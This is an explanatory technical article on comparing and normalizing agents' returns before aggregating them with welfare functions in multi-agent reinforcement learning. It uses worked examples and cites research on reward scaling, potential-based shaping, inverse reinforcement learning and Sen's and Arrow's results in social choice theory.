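# Comparing and Normalizing Agents' Returns Before Aggregating Them

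## Agents' rewards, returns and measures of collective welfare

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies groups of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own numerical rewards. A welfare function combines the agents' results into a single number that measures how well the group does. Researchers use these numbers to train groups of agents and to compare groups. Welfare functions come from welfare economics, where economists have long needed a common measure of gain to add up or compare what different parties gain. The same problem arises with artificial agents because whoever writes an agent's reward function picks its scale, often for convenience, and many welfare functions favor a different course of action for the group when that scale changes.

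### From one agent to several

A single agent acts in steps. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is one number. Its policy is the rule that fixes which action it takes in each situation, or with what probability it takes each one. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Often later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

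G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late adds 0.81. Chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy itself, so the same policy yields different returns in different episodes. The expected return is their average, and learning consists of adjusting the policy to raise it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, extends the single-agent setting to many agents with two substitutions. The environment responds to a joint action, which contains one action from each agent, instead of a single agent's action, and it returns a list of rewards, one per agent, instead of a single number. A joint policy π specifies how all the agents act in every situation. Each agent i has its own expected return Uᵢ(π), which depends on everyone's behavior.

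The prisoner's dilemma is about the smallest example. Two agents each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Garrido-Merchán calculates that under the joint policy in which the first agent cooperates half the time and the second a quarter of the time, their expected returns are 1.375 and 2.625. Each agent gets a higher return by defecting, whatever the other does, so two agents that each maximize their own return get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

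Games that spread this conflict over many steps are called sequential social dilemmas. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents on several of them in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In Clean Up, apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean; eating an apple earns 1 and cleaning earns nothing. In Escape Room with five agents, each agent that pulls a lever loses 1. If at least three pull it in the same step, a door opens and every agent standing at the door earns 10. The group's highest possible total in one episode is 17, when three agents lose 1 each and two gain 10 each. Agents that learn only from their own rewards never pull the lever, so everyone gets 0.

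### Three welfare functions

The utilitarian sum adds the expected returns:

W(π) = U₁(π) + U₂(π) + … + Uₙ(π)

It measures total output and is indifferent to who receives it. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard complaint in one line: the sum ranks a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 above one that gives them 4 each. (Their setting has one learner serving several users, but the mathematics of combining the returns is the same.)

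Maximin depends only on the worst-off agent:

W(π) = min { U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π) }

Under maximin, any gain to the agent with the lowest return outweighs any loss to the others, as long as the loss leaves no one below the previous minimum. In Escape Room, if the same three agents pull the lever in every episode, the lowest return is −1, and maximin ranks the escape below doing nothing. If the agents take turns, each averages 17/5 = 3.4, and maximin, like the sum, ranks the escape above doing nothing.

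Nash welfare multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline:

W(π) = (U₁(π) − d₁) × (U₂(π) − d₂) × … × (Uₙ(π) − dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the return that counts as zero gain for agent i, and choosing it is a separate problem. As long as every gain is positive, maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the gains' logarithms, so equal proportional improvements count equally. Raising one agent's gain from 3 to 6 doubles the product, and so does raising another's from 6 to 12, although the second change adds twice as much to the sum of the gains. If any agent's gain is zero, the product is zero.

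With baselines of zero and positive returns, all three belong to one family, the generalized p-means, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, write as

f(U, p) = ( (U₁ᵖ + … + Uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the average return, which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. As p falls to 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the Nash product, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum return. Lower values of p give more weight to the agents with the lowest returns. Fan and colleagues note that for every p below 1, moving a unit of return from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises welfare, provided that the transfer does not reverse their positions. At p = 1, the transfer leaves welfare unchanged. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different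 best policy, so the choice of welfare function matters even after the units of return are settled.

Averaging over episodes before or after applying a welfare function can change which policy scores higher. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and a policy that always gives each slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher Nash welfare when it is calculated from expected returns. But if Nash welfare is calculated for each episode and then averaged, the first policy scores 0, because one user gets nothing in every episode. The order makes no difference when welfare is the sum of returns. The formulas above take expected returns first, which suits policies that run many times.

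### Three joint policies and a change of units

Suppose that two agents, A and B, have only three joint policies available, X, Y and Z, with the expected returns below. The feasible set is the set of available joint policies. Nash welfare uses a baseline of zero for both agents.

| Joint policy | A's return | B's return | Sum | Lowest return | Nash product | B's return × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
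| X | 10 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **3** | **18** | 30 | 36 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | **40** |

With the returns as first given, X has the largest sum and Z the smallest. If B's designer multiplies all of B's rewards by 10, the sums for X, Y and Z become 10, 36 and 40, so Z now has the largest. This happens even though nothing about A has changed, B still ranks Z above Y and Y above X, and B's preference for Z over X is still four-thirds as large as its preference for Y over X.

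Factors other than 10 can also change which policy has the largest sum. If B's rewards are k times the original, the sums for X, Y and Z are 10, 6 + 3k and 4k. X has the largest sum for k below 4/3, Y for k between 4/3 and 6, and Z for k above 6. Each policy is therefore best for the group under some choice of units for B's rewards.

An easy theorem shows that the rescaling does not change B's aims. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) states it for a single positive factor s applied to all agents' rewards. Every return is multiplied by s, so each agent's preferences over joint policies stay the same, and so do its best responses to the others and the game's Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Separate positive factors for each agent also preserve these properties, since an agent's best response depends only on how its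 own returns compare with each other. The theorem applies to the game but not to the learning algorithm. In the paper's experiments, larger rewards made learned cooperation less stable in some network designs, even though the incentives were identical.

Rescaling rewards can also be a deliberate way to weight agents. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which defines welfare as a sum of discounted payoffs, notes that this sum can represent any weighted sum, because one can multiply each agent's rewards by its weight. Multiplying B's rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect as counting B ten times as much as A. A designer may intend this, but one who only meant to change the units of B's rewards gives B the same extra weight by accident, and the resulting sum does not show which happened.

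After the change, Y is still the best option under both maximin and Nash welfare, with a lowest return of 6 and a product of returns of 180. Maximin's choice happens to stay the same here, but other changes to B's reward function, such as adding a constant, can alter it. Sen's classification of welfare functions by the comparisons they require shows which changes can affect each function's choice.

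### Why one agent or a shared reward avoids the problem

With only one agent, there are no competing interests to trade off. Multiplying the agent's rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by that constant, so the best policy stays the same. The sum, the minimum and (given positive gains) the product all reduce to that agent's return.

When the whole team shares one reward, the measures of collective welfare also rank policies identically. If every agent's expected return is U(π), the sum is n times U(π) and the minimum is U(π), so both rise exactly when U(π) does, as does the product while gains are positive. Rescaling each agent's copy by a separate positive factor would not change the ranking. With factors a₁ to aₙ, the sum is (a₁ + … + aₙ)U(π), which is still a positive multiple of U(π). Garrido-Merchán therefore calls this the only setting in which "optimal" is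 unambiguous. The remaining difficulty is getting agents that act separately to settle on the same optimum.

Different reward functions are necessary for the reversal but not sufficient. The agents must also rank some feasible policies differently. Suppose a fourth policy gave A a return of 5 and B a return of 2. Both agents do better under Y, so multiplying either agent's rewards by a positive number could not raise the fourth policy's sum above Y's. But A and B rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders. Moving from X to Y lowers A's return by 4 and raises B's by 3. Whether the group gains depends on how many of A's units one of B's units is worth, which the two reward functions don't specify.

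### Welfare as an objective and as a score

Researchers can use a welfare function as the objective that training aims to increase, in which case a different function can lead agents to behave differently. They can also use it to score agents after training, even if those agents learned from a different objective, and changing the function then changes only the evaluation.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used welfare as an objective. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the software that a second language model used to write control programs for ten agents in a version of Clean Up, and kept a rewrite only if it raised the chosen welfare function. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, optimizing the sum of returns yielded a total reward of 3.20 per step and a score of 0.55 on an equality index that reaches 1 when all returns are the same. Optimizing the lowest return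 yielded 3.16 and 0.98. Every run that optimized the lowest return added an explicit way to share the work, usually a cleaning rota, and no run that optimized the sum did so. Each combination of model and objective had only two runs, but the qualitative difference held in all of them.

A measure of collective welfare also has to be learnable if agents are trained on it, but not if it is only used to score them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes agents trained on summed rewards in a simulated market of companies and investors. With more than two companies and two investors, standard algorithms failed to find policies that maximized this sum. The suggested reason is that each agent has more trouble detecting its own contribution to the total as the group grows. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement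 Learning* treats fairness as maximizing a welfare function and proposes a special network architecture for doing so.

Mohamed and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards plus various terms for concern about others, then used welfare as a score, reporting the sum of returns, the lowest return and Nash welfare. In Clean Up with five agents, the learner with the highest sum collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 70, against an average return of about 300. (Nash welfare is not zero here because their formula adds 1 to each return before multiplying.) Another learner's sum was about 12% lower, but its agents shared both apples and cleaning almost equally, and its Nash welfare was 270. The scores also served slightly as objectives, as they must in many other studies, because the researchers used them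 to choose training settings. Across the settings they tried for Clean Up, choosing by the sum led to a different kind of learner than choosing by Nash welfare.

Most studies of social dilemmas report the plain sum of returns, often called "efficiency" and sometimes divided by the length of the episode. Gallego and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) both do this, and add measures of equality and of how long resources last. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) pairs the sum with an equality index because single numbers can mask high inequality. However, an equality index is no substitute for a welfare function. Under one of Gallego's comparison methods, every agent ended up cleaning and none ate, which gave a perfect equality score of 1.00 but a total reward of −2.87 per step. An equality index also depends on the units of each agent's rewards.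 By Gallego's formula, policy Y in the table scores 0.83, but only 0.67 if B's rewards are made ten times larger.

Summing returns has caused little trouble in these games because their designers usually give every agent the same reward for the same event. If an apple is worth 1 to everyone, the sum is the number of apples eaten minus any penalties. Some recent work drops this assumption. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies dilemmas in which agents receive different rewards for the same coin or apple, and Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents received 2 per apple instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return, whichever learning method the group used. Apples are the only source of reward in the game as described, so doubling their value to an agent is exactly a change of scale. If one of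 these two agents eats an apple that one of the other three would have eaten, the group's sum rises by 1 even though the group has eaten no more apples.

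## What an agent's behaviour leaves open about its reward function

Someone who watched the Clean Up agents without seeing their rewards would have had little chance of picking out the two that received 2 per apple. An agent's behaviour is evidence of how it ranks policies, but many reward functions produce the same ranking. Which of these functions an agent has does not affect its choices, but it does affect the result when someone combines its returns with another agent's.

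### Utility is unique up to scale and offset

Suppose a person can rank lotteries as well as outcomes, where a lottery might be a 75% chance of one outcome and a 25% chance of another. In the classic result on choice under risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that if the person's preferences meet four conditions, one can give every outcome a number u, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. First, the person must be able to compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons must be transitive. Third, if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion must not change which of the two is better.

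These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Two utilities u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

Agent B's returns from X, Y and Z are 0, 3 and 4. B is indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Z and a 1/4 chance of X, since 3/4 × 4 = 3. Any utilities that represent B's preferences must therefore put Y three-quarters of the way from X to Z. Returns of (0, 30, 40), (100, 103, 104) and (−4, −1, 0) all do this, so B's choices among lotteries cannot distinguish between them. Likewise, any utilities that represent A's preferences must put Y six-tenths of the way from Z to X. The two agents' choices do not determine how large B's gap between X and Z is relative to A's.

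In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are whole episodes and the return serves as the utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that preferences over lotteries of episodes determine returns up to the same a and b. Sometimes lotteries are unnecessary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every conceivable infinite sequence of states and actions the same way, their returns differ only in scale and offset. That ranking must include sequences that cannot happen in the agent's environment. A ranking of X, Y and Z alone is much less informative, because B's order would also fit returns of 0, 1 and 4.

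### How changes to rewards reach the return

Designers set rewards, and the return follows from them. Multiplying all of B's rewards by 10 left its ranking of policies intact, as any positive factor would. Adding a constant is more delicate. If an agent receives an extra c at every step and never stops, its return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to the return of every policy. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, treat the reward functions R and aR + b as equivalent for this reason, since the agents in their setting act forever.

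If the episode ends after T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step raises the return by c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), or cT without discounting. This increase is the same for all policies only if their episodes have the same length. For example, one policy might earn a reward of 1 and end the episode in a single step, while another earns 0.5 in total over ten steps. Without discounting, the first is better. Adding 0.1 to the reward at each step changes the returns to 1.1 and 1.5, which makes the second better. The order reverses when c exceeds 1/18, or about 0.056.

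Designers often exploit this effect. Without discounting, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise gains nothing by leaving sooner. Adding −1 per step makes the fastest exit best, while adding a positive reward per step could make it best never to leave. The constant is part of the task here, so an analyst who removes it to make agents comparable changes which policies are best for them.

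In other tasks the constant has no influence on behavior. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, trained twelve agents in a version of Harvest, a game in which apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many other apples surround them. Each apple earns 1, and every agent loses 0.01 at every step. Because all episodes last exactly 250 steps, the penalty lowers each agent's undiscounted return by 2.5 under every joint policy. At the γ of 0.99 that the agents trained with, the reduction is

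0.01 × (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.92

No agent can shorten the episode, so removing the penalty would not change how any agent ranks joint policies. The penalty does change the returns that go into a welfare function. An agent that picks two apples has an undiscounted return of −0.5 with the penalty and 2 without it, and a single negative return makes a Nash product with a baseline of zero meaningless.

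### Potential-based shaping and the full list of harmless changes

Rewards can also change by a different amount at every step without affecting the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of giving a learner additional rewards as guidance, for instance for getting closer to a goal. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behavior. In their safe version, the designer picks a number Φ(s) for every state s, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over three steps, the additions come to

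[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate states' potentials cancel. In an endless run, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, and in an episode that ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 at the start, 5 halfway and 0 at the goal, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects extra rewards of 2.5 and −5, which total 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 after discounting. An agent that first waits one step at the start collects −0.2, 2.5 and −5, which total −0.2 + 2.25 − 4.05 = −2 after discounting. The intermediate potentials cancel whichever agent is acting, so each agent in a group could have its own potential function, and each agent's return would shift by its own fixed amount under every joint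 policy. Shaping intended only to speed up one agent's learning can therefore raise or lower that agent's returns relative to the other agents' returns.

Adding a constant reward c at each step of an endless run is a special case of potential-based shaping, with Φ set to −c/(1−γ) in every state. This fails when episodes can end early, because the potential has to be zero in the final state, so the last step must add c/(1−γ) instead of c. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent would need to receive 0.1 at every earlier step and 1 at the last, which makes up for the rewards it misses by finishing sooner.

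Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from positive scaling, potential-based shaping is the only change to a reward function that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a simple test for a known environment. An added reward preserves the ranking of policies, whatever the original rewards were, if and only if every policy has the same expected return under the added reward alone. The Harvest penalty meets this condition, but a bonus per step in the maze does not.

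If the environment is known, the reward function can change in one more way. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second give the same expected reward as 5 in both. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) quotes a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and this kind of redistribution. Redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged, shaping adds a constant to them and scaling multiplies them, so a complete ranking of policies also determines expected returns up to scale and offset. But redistribution is safe only while the probabilities stay the same. If the second state becomes 90% likely, the expected reward is 9 with the unequal rewards and still 5 with the equal ones.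 *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that shaping remains harmless when the environment's dynamics change.

### Different discount factors

Agents with identical reward functions can have returns of very different sizes if they discount differently. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, a set of worked exercises for a reinforcement learning course, shows that when no reward exceeds R_max, no return exceeds R_max/(1−γ). An agent that receives 1 at every step of an endless run has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the returns of two such agents are summed, the agent with γ = 0.99 contributes ten times as much as the other.

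The exercises also suggest multiplying rewards that are never negative by (1−γ)/R_max, which keeps every return between 0 and 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. This makes returns from steady rewards comparable across agents, but it introduces a difference for one-off rewards. A reward of 1 at the first step adds 1 to both agents' returns before the scaling, but 0.1 to one and 0.01 to the other after it.

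No single scaling factor can fix this, because the discount factor affects what the agent prefers as well as the scale of its returns. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later does better to take the first if γ = 0.9, since the later reward is worth only 0.70 to it. If γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent does better to wait.

### What can be inferred from choices

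So far the reward function has been known, but researchers have to estimate it for people and for programs whose rewards nobody recorded. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, which requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on rewards.

Assuming that the agent always acts optimally lets us infer little about its reward function. Alamdari and colleagues note that observing such an agent can never distinguish between reward functions that are positive affine transformations of each other. The ambiguity extends beyond these transformations. If B picks Z when all three policies are available, its returns from X, Y and Z could be (0, 3, 4) or (3, 0, 4), which rank X and Y in opposite orders.

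Researchers more often assume that agents make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For choices between two options, the standard version is the Bradley–Terry model. With returns G₁ and G₂, the probability of choosing the first option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Rearranged, this gives ln(P/(1−P)) = β(G₁ − G₂), so the frequency of each choice reveals the size of the gap. At β = 1, agent B would choose Z over Y 73% of the time and Z over X 98% of the time, and an observer could work back from these frequencies to gaps of 1 and 4. A similar formula, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, describes noisy behavior within an episode.

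Skalse and colleagues proved that, with β known and unlimited data, this kind of noisy behavior determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, so its scale is no longer ambiguous. Noisy choices between complete episodes also fix the scale of returns, leaving only the offset undetermined. An agent that never errs would reveal less, since it would always choose Z over both Y and X. Skalse and colleagues caution that the extra information depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not supply it.

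The scale in these results comes from the assumed β. Only the product β(G₁ − G₂) appears in the formula, so a return gap of 1 at β = 1 predicts the same choices as a return gap of 0.5 at β = 2. An analyst who sets β to 1 therefore measures an agent's returns in units of that agent's choice noise.

The offset cancels in the subtraction, so choices between complete episodes don't reveal it. In theory, Skalse and colleagues show, the offset is no longer arbitrary if a judge can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, because an empty fragment has a return of zero by definition. But few people could say whether three seconds of a robot's behavior are better than no behavior.

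In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Zhong, Gao and colleagues estimate a separate reward function for each of several parties from its choices between pairs of options, such as a language model's responses, and then pick one policy for all of them. Every party's reward includes the same constant offset C₀, which they had to set themselves because it has no effect on any predicted choice. They make C₀ large enough to keep all the values positive, but acknowledge that a different C₀ may lead to a different welfare-maximizing policy.

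### Whether choice noise is a fair unit

Zhong and colleagues' formula has no separate β for each party, which amounts to setting β to 1 for everyone. One unit of reward is then the gap at which a party chooses the better of two options 73% of the time. Usefully, the inferred rewards don't depend on the designer's units. If someone multiplies B's rewards by 10 on paper and B's choices stay the same, the inferred rewards stay the same too.

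People and programs make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how much is at stake. Suppose A and B choose repeatedly between pairs of joint policies, and A's true β is 1 while B, a more careful chooser, has a β of 10. An analyst who assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate the gaps between A's returns correctly but estimate B's at ten times their size. B's inferred returns are then (0, 30, 40), up to an added constant, and the sum favors Z instead of X. A change of units produced the same reversal earlier, but here B's carefulness causes it. Similarly, a person who answers in a hurry would lose influence.

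Disagreement within a party has a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a group of people who supply its comparisons. If 73% of the members always choose Z over Y and the rest always choose Y over Z, their pooled choices look just like those of one person who picks Z 73% of the time. The estimated gap is 1 in both cases, even if every member cares a lot about the result.

For artificial agents, β can be a training setting. Some learning algorithms maximize the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, and the weight on that bonus is 1/β. If an engineer halves the weight, the agent errs less often. An observer who assumes a fixed β will then infer rewards twice as large, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A unit of reward that depends on this setting is therefore at least as arbitrary as the designer's original unit.

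Estimating each agent's β separately would help, but that requires choices whose stakes are already known to be equal for both agents, and comparing those stakes is the original problem. The analyst also can't count on the noise model being right. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human choice will be entirely free of error. For example, most methods assume that people discount exponentially and are neutral toward risk, but extensive evidence contradicts both assumptions. Learning the model of choice from the same data as the rewards doesn't solve this problem either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions always remain if the learner favors simple explanations.

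A wrong β may do no harm with one agent, but in a sum over several agents it changes how much each one counts. Choice noise is a fair unit for comparing agents only if we have independent reason to think they would err equally often when the stakes were equal. That is plausible for copies of one program trained the same way, but much harder to defend for two people who differ in patience, attention or experience with the task.

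## Sen's classification of what each welfare function must compare

An agent's choices don't determine the scale or offset of its returns. If changing either one changes which joint policy a welfare function picks, the function requires information that the agents' choices don't supply. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) gave economists a systematic way to find out how much information each welfare function requires. They list the changes to the agents' returns that count as mere changes of description, then check whether the welfare function ranks the policies the same way after every such change.

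### Social welfare functionals and the invariance condition

Sen starts from a profile, which lists one utility function per agent. Each function assigns a number to every available option. For learning agents, the options are joint policies and the utilities are expected returns, so the returns of A and B from X, Y and Z form a profile. A social welfare functional turns each profile into a ranking of the options. The ranking must be transitive and must compare every pair of options, with ties allowed.

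Any welfare function yields a social welfare functional that ranks options by their welfare value. But a functional could also use the sum for one profile and maximin for another, or put X first because of its name. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give three conditions that together exclude such rules. Unlimited domain requires the functional to produce a ranking for every possible profile. Pareto indifference requires two options to tie if each agent gets the same utility from both. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the agents' utilities from those two. If there are at least three options, a functional with an unlimited domain meets the other two conditions exactly when a single ordering of lists of utilities determines all its rankings. The list (6, 3) then compares with (10, 0) in the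 same way whichever policies produce them.

The invariance condition in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) requires the functional to produce the same ranking from any two profiles that carry the same usable information. Two profiles are equivalent in this sense if a permitted transformation (φ₁, …, φₙ) turns one into the other by replacing each agent's uᵢ with φᵢ(uᵢ). A comparison is meaningful if it is true in all equivalent profiles or false in all of them. Suppose each agent's returns can have any positive scale and any offset, chosen separately for each agent. It is then meaningful to say that B gets more from Z than from Y, but not that A gets more from Y than B does, because multiplying B's returns by 10 changes B's return from Y from 3 to 30, while A's can stay at 6.

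### Which welfare functions survive which changes

The more transformations a class permits, the less information a profile carries and the fewer welfare functions keep their rankings under all of them. The table lists six classes from the survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. "Yes" means the welfare function ranks options the same way after every permitted transformation. Nash welfare has a baseline of zero throughout, and all scale factors a and aᵢ are positive.

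| Class | Permitted change to agent i's returns | Comparable between agents | Sum | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(u), any increasing function for each agent | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢu + bᵢ | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Ordinal, level-comparable | φ(u), one increasing function for all | Levels | No | Yes | No |
| Unit-comparable | au + bᵢ | Differences | Yes | No | No |
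| Fully comparable | au + b | Levels and differences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio-scale, non-comparable (positive returns) | aᵢu | The position of zero | No | No | Yes |

The sum's ranking stays the same whenever all agents share one scale factor, because changing each agent's returns from u to au + bᵢ multiplies every total by a and adds the same constant to it. For example, adding 10 to B's returns changes the totals for X, Y and Z from 10, 9 and 4 to 20, 19 and 14. Separate scale factors can change the ranking, as multiplying B's returns by 10 showed. So can changes that preserve only the order of levels. Taking the square root of every return makes the totals about 3.2, 4.2 and 2, which puts Y ahead of X.

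Taking square roots does not change maximin's ranking of Y first, because a change common to all agents leaves the worst-off agent worst off. The lowest returns become 0, 1.7 and 0. Separate offsets can change which policy ranks first. Adding 10 to B's returns makes the lowest returns 10, 6 and 0, so X replaces Y. Separate scale factors can also change the ranking, but showing this requires another policy, because X and Z each leave one agent with 0 under any scaling. A policy with returns of (4, 3.5) has a higher lowest return than Y, 3.5 to 3, but multiplying B's returns by ten puts Y ahead, 6 to 4.

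Multiplying each agent's returns by a separate scale factor doesn't change Nash welfare's ranking, because this multiplies every policy's product by the same number. Adding an offset can change the ranking, even if it is the same for both agents. Adding 20 to all returns gives X a product of 30 × 20 = 600, Y 26 × 23 = 598 and Z 20 × 24 = 480, so X overtakes Y. If each agent's gains are instead measured from its return under a named default policy, offsets cancel, and Nash welfare's ranking of policies that improve on the default for everyone also stays the same under the changes in the second row. However, the ranking of two policies then depends on a third, the default, which violates independence.

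Most of the other generalized p-means fail in all six rows. They need a smaller class, in which all agents' returns are positive and only a common scale factor can change. Multiplying every return by *a* also multiplies the p-mean by *a*, so the ranking it gives stays the same. In this class it makes sense to say that one agent's return is twice another's.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

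No welfare function could pass in either of the first two rows without making one agent a dictator. For the first row this is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists its four conditions for a rule that turns the agents' individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a group ranking for every combination of individual rankings.
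- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

With at least three options and a finite number of agents, no rule meets all four. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. If three agents rank three options as pqr, qrp and rpq, majorities prefer p to q, q to r and r to p, which is not a ranking.

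Sen extended Arrow's theorem to cardinal utilities that are not comparable between agents, the class in the second row. B's returns now carry the information that Y lies three-quarters of the way from X to Z. But this fact involves three policies, and as Roberts explains, independence rules out such information when the rule ranks two, which leaves only the order of each agent's two returns. Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers* that whatever an increasing function does to two numbers, some positive affine transformation does too. For example, B's returns from X and Y are 0 and 3, and multiplying by 1/30 and adding 5 turns them into 5 and 5.1. For two policies at a time, the second row therefore permits every change that the first row does, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

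A diagram proves the result for two agents. The argument is shorter if we also assume Pareto indifference, because one ordering of the points in a plane then determines every ranking. The horizontal axis shows A's return and the vertical axis shows B's. Horizontal and vertical lines through Y = (6, 3) divide the plane into four quadrants. By the Pareto condition, every point in the upper-right quadrant is better than Y and every point in the lower-left quadrant is worse. The agents disagree about how points in the other two quadrants compare with Y. Z = (0, 4) is in the upper left and X = (10, 0) is in the lower right.

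The rule must rank all points inside the upper-left quadrant the same way against Y. For example, changing A's returns to u/6 + 5 turns 0 into 5 and leaves 6 unchanged, while changing B's to 100u − 297 turns 4 into 103 and leaves 3 unchanged. Together, these changes move Z to (5, 103) and keep Y in place. If the rule ranks Y above Z, invariance therefore requires it to rank Y above (5, 103) too, even though A's loss relative to Y falls from 6 to 1 and B's gain rises from 1 to 100. Other scales and offsets would move Z to any other point inside the quadrant. These points cannot all tie with Y, because they would then tie with each other, and (5, 103) is better than Z for both agents. So the rule must rank the whole quadrant above Y or the whole quadrant below it.

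The lower-right quadrant must compare with Y in the opposite way. Adding 6 to A's returns and subtracting 1 from B's moves Z to (6, 3), where Y was, and moves Y to (12, 2), in the lower-right quadrant. If Y was better than Z, then (12, 2) is better than (6, 3), and so is the rest of its quadrant, including X. If Z was better than Y, the whole quadrant is worse than (6, 3).

The points better than Y therefore include either both right-hand quadrants or both upper quadrants. In the first case the ranking follows A's strict preferences, and in the second it follows B's. This also holds on the lines between quadrants. For example, if the upper-left quadrant is better than Y, then (5, 4) is better than Y, and (6, 5) is better still because both agents prefer it to (5, 4). Adding constants to the agents' returns can move Y to any other point, so the same agent decides everywhere and is a dictator.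 The rule picks X if A is the dictator and Z if B is, and never picks Y.

### What each kind of comparison leads to

Once the agents' returns are comparable in some respect, an aggregation rule no longer has to make one agent a dictator, but a few further conditions often rule out all but one welfare function.

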